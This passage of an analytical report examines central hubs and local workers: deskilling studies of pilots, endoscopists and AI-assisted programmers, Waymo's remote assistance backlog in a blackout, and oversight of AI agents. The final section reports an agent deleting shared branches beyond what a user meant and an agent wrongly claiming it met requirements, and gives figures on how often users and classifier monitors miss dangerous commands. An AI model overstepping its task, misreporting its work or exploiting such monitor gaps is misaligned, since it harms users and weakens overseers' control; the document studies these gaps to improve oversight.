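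The third outcome is best for the company. If a report takes 20 seconds and measuring the carton takes five minutes, the company recovers that time after eight orders. But the packer who makes the report loses 20 seconds and gains almost nothing. If the system times every scan, that packer looks worse than one who doesn't report the problem. The company could fix this by pausing the timer during a report, or by counting a useful report as a completed package.

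One report could also be a mistake, so the company needs a rule for when to investigate. Suppose packers reject the recommended box for 5.8% of orders for reasons unrelated to the catalogue. Three different packers in a row would then reject the box for a product by chance only about once in 5,000 times, so three rejections in a row would be a good reason to measure the carton. If the company applied this test once to each of 100,000 products, it would get about 20 false alarms, which would take less than two hours to check.

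An awkwardly shaped item could also lead several packers to reject the same box. Measuring the item would help separate the two kinds of departure that Sun and colleagues describe. If the catalogue measurements are wrong, the packers had better information and the company should correct the data. If the measurements are right, the packing plan may be too complicated, and a clearer instruction or a larger box would help.

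A delivery driver's correction can be harder to interpret because nobody else sees the reason for it. Suppose the planned route sends a van to an office at 8:30, but the gate does not open until 9:00. The driver delivers to the next street first and comes back. This makes the route longer than planned, so a manager who looks only at distance would count a sensible decision as an error. Software that copied the driver's route would avoid the wasted visit, but might keep making the detour after the office changed its hours. If the driver could record "gate closed" with one tap, the company could add the opening time to the address for every driver.

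Software that adopts workers' corrections also needs a way to detect when those corrections are no longer necessary. For the kettle, it could keep recommending the smaller box for a random 1% of orders. Two packers a day would then try that box, and if the manufacturer went back to the thinner carton, the company would probably find out within a few days.

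## Skill loss measured in pilots, doctors and programmers

Airlines, police forces and warehouse companies rarely test what their workers can do without the hub, so the claim that hubs weaken workers' skills rests mostly on inference. The closest measurements come from studies of automation that workers use directly, such as an autopilot, software that marks growths on a doctor's screen, or a coding assistant. These tools involve no remote staff, but like a hub, they take over part of a job that someone may later have to do alone. The pilots in these studies used older automation, while the doctors and programmers used modern AI.

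### Which skills airline pilots kept

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying. A copilot carried out their instructions but gave no advice.

Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. Without either aid, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses during the arrival. Their worst results came when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they strayed by more than 10 knots from 12 of the 32 speeds they had to hold.

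The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer, which normally follows the route and shows the plane's position on a map. They had to use radio beacons, read the chart and work out what came next. Only one of the 16 made no errors. Nearly all could still tune in a beacon and fly to it, but seven were off by at least two nautical miles when judging where to abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the heading printed on the chart, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

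Most of the pilots had practised neither skill recently, so lack of practice alone does not explain why one lasted better. Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment in which trained pilots stopped flying for four months. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but they became significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

The 747 pilots also had trouble with faulty instruments. Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the automatic warnings and gave each pilot a faulty altimeter, while the other altimeters still worked. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check another altimeter, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half the group set it off at least four times. Pilots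 who had trained with puzzling instrument readings did no better, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

About every two minutes during the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about flying. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, which may mean that pilots who follow what the automation is doing keep their skills better. But easily distracted people might make more errors even if they had lost no skill. Some loss is likely, since all 16 pilots remembered thorough training in beacon navigation, but the study has no earlier test of them to show how much.

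### Recent practice and flying by hand

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found less reassuring results for hand-eye skills in *Flying the Needles*. They had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand, following a radio beam down to the runway, and measured how far each strayed from it. Long-haul pilots, who fly only a few times a month and rely heavily on automation, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did.

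The two studies are compatible because Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, while Haslbeck and Hoermann's measure could also pick up small ones. A pilot may become less precise long before the flight becomes dangerous. But long-haul pilots also make fewer landings, so automation is only part of the explanation. In an earlier study, *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to perform five basic manoeuvres without automation and found that their flying fell below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate.

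### Rules on manual flying

US rules require airlines to train pilots in certain manual manoeuvres, including a hand-flown departure and arrival, but hand flying on passenger flights is only recommended. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) advises airlines to permit and encourage it, at least occasionally for the whole departure and arrival. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. It also recommends unexpected scenarios in training, because pilots know many of the usual exercises too well for these to measure their skill. This fits the poor results with faulty instruments in the 747 simulator.

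Europe's regulator, EASA, is more cautious. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), it encourages manual flying practice on normal flights "when feasible", but wants airlines to assess carefully when it is safe. Some European airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. AOPA, an American pilots' association, supports the FAA's advice and urges private and corporate pilots to follow it too.

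Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of 23 airlines in which 30% admitted knowing little about how well their pilots fly manually. Respondents said that many airlines discourage or prohibit manual flying practice on normal flights, and that pilots avoid flying manually because they fear their deviations will show up in flight data monitoring, the airline's analysis of flight recordings.

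This suggests another way a hub could cause deskilling. Pilots practise manual flying less because someone may question an imprecise approach, even though the monitoring staff do not take over any flying. The survey comments do not show how common this is. EASA wants airlines to use the same monitoring to track how manual flying affects precision, which will be difficult if the monitoring discourages pilots from flying manually. An airline could let pilots declare a practice approach in advance and follow up only on deviations that threatened safety.

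### Polish doctors before and after AI

The best-known medical evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. As part of a randomised trial, the equipment switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors kept working both with and without it.

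The 19 doctors were highly experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues compared roughly three months before the centres introduced the AI with three months afterwards, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction.

| Period | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
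| After AI arrived, switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before, but they found too few to rule out a change.

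The main difficulty is that the centres became much busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 over periods of similar length. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have spent less time looking. The study has no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their searching.

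The last row of the table is another reason for caution, because even with AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had unaided a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI had weakened the doctors' unaided performance, and that earlier trials may therefore have overstated its benefits by comparing it with weakened doctors. But a change in patients or a faster pace of work would also lower both of the later figures. The suspension of screening also affected Polish centres that had no AI, so their data could help separate these explanations.

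Romańczyk, one of the study's leaders, called the result a surprise and suspected that overreliance was part of the cause (Fortune, 2025). Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping them. If doctors have become less attentive without AI, their detection rate might recover quickly once they get used to working alone again, but recovery would probably take longer if they have forgotten what a subtle growth looks like.

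Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls their findings on colonoscopy with AI a "reassuring signal". The Polish result is a good reason to test doctors' unaided performance regularly, but it is too uncertain to use for predicting how much skill a hospital's doctors would lose.

### Remote intensive care

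Remote intensive care is a true hub. Specialists in another building use video and electronic records to advise bedside staff, and may also watch patients' vital signs. Hospitals usually adopt it because intensive-care specialists are in short supply. It does not require modern AI.

Pereira, Noritomi and colleagues tested daily rounds led by a remote specialist in the TELESCOPE trial of 30 Brazilian intensive care units (*Effect of Tele-ICU on Clinical Outcomes of Critically Ill Patients*). Patients stayed an average of 8.1 days in units with remote rounds and 7.1 days in units with usual care, a difference that could be due to chance (HealthDay's *Tele-ICU Rounds Ineffective in Shortening ICU Stay for Patients* (2024)). The pandemic may have strained the units during the trial, but the research institute ISGlobal notes that it is unclear why this would affect one group more than the other.

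Studies without random assignment have been more favourable. *Impact of Tele-Intensive Care Units on the Clinical Outcomes* found that Brazilian Covid patients were less likely to die in intensive care if the remote team discussed them on a larger share of their days there. The randomised trial is stronger evidence, because in a study like this one a patient who dies within hours may never reach a round, which could make the rounds look more protective than they are.

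None of this shows whether bedside staff became more or less skilled. A second trial, TELESCOPE 2, adds remote nurses, physiotherapists and pharmacists, along with help in managing quality and safety. It covers 25 units that started at different times between January 2024 and January 2026. *Statistical analysis plan for a stepped-wedge cluster randomized clinical trial* (dos Santos, Chaves and colleagues, 2026) lists the trial's measures as length of stay, deaths, complications and whether patients received recommended care, with no test of what bedside staff can do by themselves.

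In such a trial, researchers could test bedside doctors on the same kind of written cases before the remote team started and a year later, and compare their results with those of doctors in units still waiting to start. They could also count how often bedside staff noticed a deteriorating patient before the remote team did.

### Programmers learning a new library

While the pilots and endoscopists already had the skills in question, the 52 programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) were learning something new. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience, but none had used Trio, a library of Python code for running several operations at once.

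Each participant had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. The others had only instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference. The gap is 0.74 standard deviations, so if scores were roughly bell-shaped, a random person without AI would outscore a random AI user about 70% of the time. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent several minutes writing questions to the assistant.

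The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Participants without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them without help, while those with AI typically ran into one. This fits Bainbridge's argument about hands-on practice.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant.

| How participants used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
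| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

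People who asked for explanations learned far more than those who handed over the work, and those who asked only about concepts were almost as fast. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

One critic quoted by InfoQ (2026) argued that the experiment concerns learning new things and does not show how AI affects programmers in general. That is correct, though programmers often have to learn new tools at work. The assistant in the experiment used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents that work more autonomously to reduce learning further, because people wouldn't have to think about what to ask.

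Other experiments confirm that AI can either help or harm learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes a supervised test by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who asked for explanations, while those who had the AI generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

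### Forgetting a skill and never learning it

The colonoscopy result can be put on roughly the same scale as the programmers' quiz. After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been before AI. Multiplying the natural logarithm of 0.69 by √3/π, a standard conversion, gives a fall of about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.74 for the programmers. Any change in a doctor's skill looks smaller on this scale because finding an adenoma depends largely on whether the patient has one. A missed adenoma can also become a cancer, while a programmer can look up a forgotten function. The larger figure therefore does not mean that the programmers' loss matters more. The 747 study has no comparable figure because it had no earlier test and no comparison group.

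The length of exposure also differed. The pilots had spent most of their careers with automation, the endoscopists about three months and the programmers at most 35 minutes. None of these studies followed people afterwards to see how long the loss lasted.

The evidence that practice reverses skill loss is encouraging but indirect. Haslbeck and Hoermann's finding about recent practice suggests that long-haul pilots could regain precision by flying manually more often, but the study did not retrain any pilots to test this. A hospital could test recovery in endoscopists by switching off the AI for a month and checking whether detection returned to its earlier level. The programmers could probably learn Trio with a few more hours of unaided work, but they would be learning it for the first time rather than recovering a familiar skill, as an expert would.

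This difference matters for local error correction because someone who has never learned how a system should behave may not notice a fault at all. By contrast, all 16 pilots noticed that the altimeter was wrong, even though many failed to deal with it properly. An organisation could also miss the problem if it tested only its existing staff before and after introducing a hub. Their scores might hold steady for years while newcomers failed to reach the same level, as Bainbridge feared would happen in automated plants.

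A dispatch office or crime centre mainly takes over planning, searching and diagnosis, and leaves the physical work to the person on the spot. If the 747 results carry over, those mental skills fade faster than the physical ones. How much skill workers lose may also depend on what the hub sends them. Unlike a warehouse scanner, a remote specialist who explains the reasons for a treatment could make bedside staff more skilled.

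## Waymo's remote assistance during the San Francisco blackout

When a power cut hit San Francisco, Waymo's cars waited in the road for answers from a remote team. The cars run on modern AI, and people at this central hub answer their questions. A robotaxi's software does not get worse from lack of practice, so deskilling cannot explain the problem. The case is therefore about the hub's capacity and the decisions reserved for it, not about whether hubs make people less skilled.

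### Answering a question and driving the car

When a Waymo car's software has trouble determining how to proceed, it sends a specific question to the company's remote assistants, who do not watch the cars continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the assistants reply with advice, which the software can use or reject. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

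California's rules distinguish remote assistance from remote driving. A remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time from another place, while a remote assistant supplies information, advice or a revised goal and the car still drives itself (California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026)). Waymo's few assistants can support its large fleet because each can answer a question in moments and turn to another car, whereas a remote driver has to stay with one car for as long as it is moving.

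Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. At Waymo, only a US team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

Waymo rejects a comparison with airline dispatchers, who follow each flight from start to finish. Its system is closer to Garicano's model, in which workers decide which problems to pass to an expert.

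The companies also say that their software would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on seven companies by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a case that casts doubt on this. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. One case cannot show how often this happens, but software that needs help with a situation may be poorly equipped to detect wrong advice about it.

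### The evening of 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases they also requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to go, and waited for a reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

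In a timeline it gave the state regulator, Waymo (2026) says that some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for remote assistance rose well above the usual number and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and began parking the cars or calling them back to their depots.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's transport, police, fire and emergency departments, includes city records that suggest problems started earlier and lasted longer. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it. This was more than two hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog probably doesn't explain every stoppage. The city received the most reports between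 6 pm and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service.

Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of nearly two per car. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars.

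The authority also reports at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car by hand, which matches the remaining 4%. Waymo points out that some of the 1,593 stops resulted from ordinary congestion, and that some of the cars it retrieved were parked out of the way. But a two-minute stop and a 40-minute stop each count once in the total, so it is a poor measure of how badly the cars blocked the streets.

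### How a queue gets out of control

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a remote centre has 20 staff who can each clear 30 requests an hour, or 600 in total. They normally receive 300 an hour. Then a blackout produces 1,500 requests in one hour, after which the rate returns to 300 an hour.

| Time since the surge began | Requests received | Requests answered | Still waiting | Wait for a new request |
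| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 375 | 150 | 225 | 23 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 750 | 300 | 450 | 45 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1,500 | 600 | 900 | 90 minutes |
| 2 hours | 1,800 | 1,200 | 600 | 60 minutes |
| 4 hours | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 | None |

After an hour, 900 requests are waiting and a new one waits 90 minutes. The queue then takes another three hours to clear, because the staff handle only 300 more requests an hour than they receive.

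A car waiting for an answer cannot reach the next dark signal and send another request, so the queue can't grow longer than the number of cars on the road. This limit offers little protection, since the queue reaches it only when the whole fleet has stopped.

The centre's managers would get almost no warning from average figures. Staff are normally busy half the time, and one such surge would add less than 0.05% to the year's requests. Ordinary variation would not reveal the danger either. If cars request help for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked van on one street and roadworks on another, the hourly total will rarely exceed about 350. Capacity for 600 is ample for that variation, but can be too little when one event gives every car in a district the same reason to request help.

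In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) modelled the staffing of a remote assistance centre and found that requests arriving in batches have a pronounced effect on its performance. They mainly considered a system in which a car sends staff many simulated situations at once, but they note that batches can arise in other ways. They also found that a remote centre needs far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car. These results are a reason to plan for surges, but they don't justify abandoning remote centres.

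Southwest's crew schedulers faced a similar surge when one storm disrupted many crews' assignments at once. Office AI agents could also cause a surge if they all request approval when a shared program fails.

The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, they may clear a car to go while the robotaxi in front of it is still waiting for an answer. Writing before Waymo published its explanation, Smith speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral. Waymo later told the city's supervisors that it had created a kind of triage system for operational problems.

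### Able to cross, but waiting for permission

Many of the waiting cars could probably have crossed safely without help, since the fleet crossed thousands of other dark signals. A human worker in the same position would have the skill to act but lack the authority. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it was starting out. They caused little delay with a small fleet but had become a bottleneck, and Waymo acknowledged after the blackout that it needed to adapt them to its current scale.

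Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems mostly right, although the software enforced the rule that kept the cars waiting.

Waymo has made two main changes. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner. In the example, stopping the surge after 15 minutes would leave a queue of 225 requests instead of 900. Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more information and lets them cross with fewer confirmations. If this cut the 1,500 requests to 600, the centre could keep up with its original 20 staff instead of needing 50.

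The second change removes some human checks when the streets are unusually confusing. Police directed traffic by hand at some intersections that evening. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) surveyed incidents involving self-driving vehicles in *When Stopping Fails* and concluded that the vehicles struggle to recognise human authority and follow gestures. A car instructed to cross dark signals more decisively might go when an officer is telling it to wait. The blackout map could also be out of date if power returns one street at a time. An error in the map could affect every car in the area, while an assistant's wrong answer usually affects only one.

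Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often the confirmations prevent a mistake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a car misjudges one dark signal in 10,000 and an assistant would catch half of these errors. Crossing 7,000 signals without asking would then add about 0.35 dangerous crossings per blackout, or roughly one every three blackouts. A city might accept that to avoid blocking ambulances, but it would probably refuse if the error rate were 50 times higher. Waymo's filing gives neither the error rate nor the share of errors that assistants catch.

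Waymo could have its cars request confirmation only in some situations. For example, they could keep asking when someone is standing in the intersection and cross by themselves when it is clear. They could also pull over if nobody answers within a minute or two, as long as there is somewhere safe to stop.

### Firefighters as roadside assistance

An ambulance sent at 5:14 pm came upon a disabled Waymo car. Staff called the company's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked a fire crew heading to a fire in Chinatown. The city had sent the company two messages asking it to keep cars away from the area, but a dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the first message.

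City dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that afternoon and evening, totaling more than two and a half hours. They probably spent most of that time on hold, including most of one 53-minute call. They were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual, mostly unrelated to the robotaxis. Eventually the mayor contacted Waymo directly. A similar but smaller problem occurred in June 2025, when five calls to the hotline got no effective response and the mayor had to send a text message.

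Firefighters who find a robotaxi in the way first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's exterior speaker. If remote staff cannot move the car, they may release control so that a firefighter can drive it. Local error correction can therefore depend on remote staff who are too busy to answer. Dealing with the car also takes firefighters away from the emergency.

Emergency crews moved at least four Waymo cars, according to city records, but Waymo knew of two. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, told a hearing in March 2026 that crews had become "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles" (The Voice of San Francisco). Waymo agreed that it relied too heavily on the crews.

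### What Waymo would not disclose

At a regulatory conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo also claimed that the number of stops was confidential, but it released the figure three weeks later. At the March hearing it declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, what its ratio of remote staff to cars was, or when it would have more capacity. It had already published the worldwide figure of 70 assistants for 3,000 cars, but this does not show how many assistants were available on the night of the blackout.

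All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their remote staff help the cars. Without the number of requests and the average time to answer one, outsiders cannot replace the invented numbers in the queue example with real ones or tell whether the changes since December are enough for a larger fleet.

### New rules and more stranded cars

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. This requirement took effect for the dedicated phone lines in July. When officials declare an emergency zone, companies have two minutes to direct their cars out of it, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV can also limit the size of a company's fleet,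 and firefighters must have access to a manual override.

These rules address the calls on hold more directly than the backlog that left cars in the road. The 30-second limit applies to people calling the company, not to requests from its cars. A company short of staff could meet the limit by moving workers from the cars' requests to the phones, which would make the cars wait longer.

The new reports on stranded cars have a similar gap. Companies must report a car that stops in a traffic lane, and how long it was there, only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. In December, this rule would have covered at most the 63 or so cars that people retrieved. Companies would not have to report a car that waited 30 minutes for an answer and then drove on, even though long waits are the clearest sign of an overloaded hub.

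A state senator has also proposed minimum ratios of remote operators to cars (NBC Palm Springs (2026)). A ratio would help in a blackout only if it were set for the worst hour rather than an average one. It might be cheaper to require companies to show, in a simulated blackout, that they can answer every car's request within a few minutes or move the car out of the way.

Other incidents in 2026 had causes that a blackout map would not address. In March, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas, and a police officer got in and drove the car away (Axios, *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, 2026). On 4 July, robotaxis blocked traffic in San Francisco after running out of charge, a problem that faster answers from a remote assistant could not fix (Popa, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, 2026).

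On 18 November, several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams (Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). This time Waymo had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before pausing service at around 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Having fewer cars on the road limits how many can need help at once, but a company can't reduce its fleet ahead of an emergency it doesn't see coming, such as a substation fire or an earthquake.

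## Who checks AI agents: users, central monitors or both

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars waited for a person to confirm steps that many of them could probably have taken alone. Companies that use AI agents for office work also have to decide which steps to check and who should check them. The user who gave the agent its task can approve each step, a central team or monitoring model can watch many agents at once, or the company can do both.

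### One deletion under each arrangement

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software and running commands on a programmer's computer, to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project, and programmers keep some on their own machines and others on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies.

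If the user must approve each step, which was Claude Code's default until August 2026, the agent shows the command and waits for approval. The user knows better than anyone what they meant, but they can stop the deletion only if they read the command closely enough to notice that it affects the server.

OpenAI monitors the agents that its own staff use. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the system's layers: probes that check a model's internal activity for warning signs, a second model that reviews the agent's behaviour, an investigative agent, an automated investigation, and a human response. If a system like this flagged the deletion, the person responding might understand the danger but would probably not know which branches the user wanted to keep.

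Claude Code's "auto mode" combines a monitor with the user. Before the agent takes a risky step, a model called a classifier decides whether to allow or block it. Anthropic expects the classifier to block this deletion, because the request was vague and the agent could not undo the result. The agent then looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

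| Arrangement | Who could stop the deletion | Who could notice it afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User approves each step | The user | The user, or a colleague whose branch is missing |
| Central monitoring | The monitoring system, if it reacts in time | The central team, the user or the colleague |
| Both | The classifier, or the user if the agent asks | The user or the colleague, and a central team if there is one |

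OpenAI also moved towards using both users and central monitors after problems with a model built for long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured, and the company paused internal access. Before restoring limited access, the company added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of steps and gave users more visibility and control.

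### Users approve almost everything

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone does not show that they were careless, because a perfect checker would have approved the same share if 97% of the commands were safe and wanted.

To find out whether people really check permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

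This looks like fatigue or habit rather than deskilling, since people don't forget what a dangerous command looks like within one session. Testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests, which would exaggerate the decline. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so programmers protecting their own work might do better.

Many users had already stopped checking each step. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

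Experienced users do keep some control in another way, through management by exception, in which they let the agent run and step in when they see a need. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of agent work, usually shorter than a minute) in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%.

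Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. This is plausible because users supplied missing technical context or a correction in about a third of them. But an agent that runs without stopping for approval also gives users more opportunities to interrupt, and the data do not show how many errors users missed. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

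Users were much more critical of plans than of single commands, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presented. Some of these plans were probably sound but not what the user wanted, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users caught errors. The high rejection rate still suggests that people pay more attention when the question is about what they want.

### People miss errors even when they look for them

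In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how people find mistakes in the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

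The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the displays, so these figures are only a rough guide. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which suggests a reason for the difference. A flowchart can make it easy to approve the general method and miss a mistake in one step.

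For the final study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the agent's full record. To compare this new display with the original, they gave each person four tasks with each. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

| | Original display | New display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgments overall | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
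| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second row follow from the paper's percentages and average scores. With the new display, people found errors faster but did not find more, and they became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Some of the display's green check marks were wrong because they repeated the agent's mistaken claim that it had met a requirement.

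Participants in the browser study caught about half of the errors, compared with less than a seventh in Anthropic's experiment. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but one likely reason is that the browser study gave participants several minutes for each answer and they knew their job was to judge it. Users approving commands in the middle of their own work have neither advantage. Several participants also said they would check less carefully in everyday life.

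Checking everything can be discouraging as well as slow. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 people with relevant expertise had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or the kinds of answer where the AI seemed weak. The study recorded their experiences but did not measure which method caught more errors.

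### What users add to a classifier

Anthropic also ran auto mode on the commands its testers had judged. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. Readers can use the published overlap between the testers and the classifier to work out what each would add to the other.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
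| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Replacing the testers with the classifier would lose six catches and gain 800. Using both would let 110 dangerous commands through, compared with 116 for the classifier alone. The testers' added value as a second check is therefore measured by the 5% of the classifier's misses that they caught, not the 13.6% they caught overall. If the two had made unrelated errors, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. They caught only six, perhaps because the commands that got past the classifier also looked less alarming to people.

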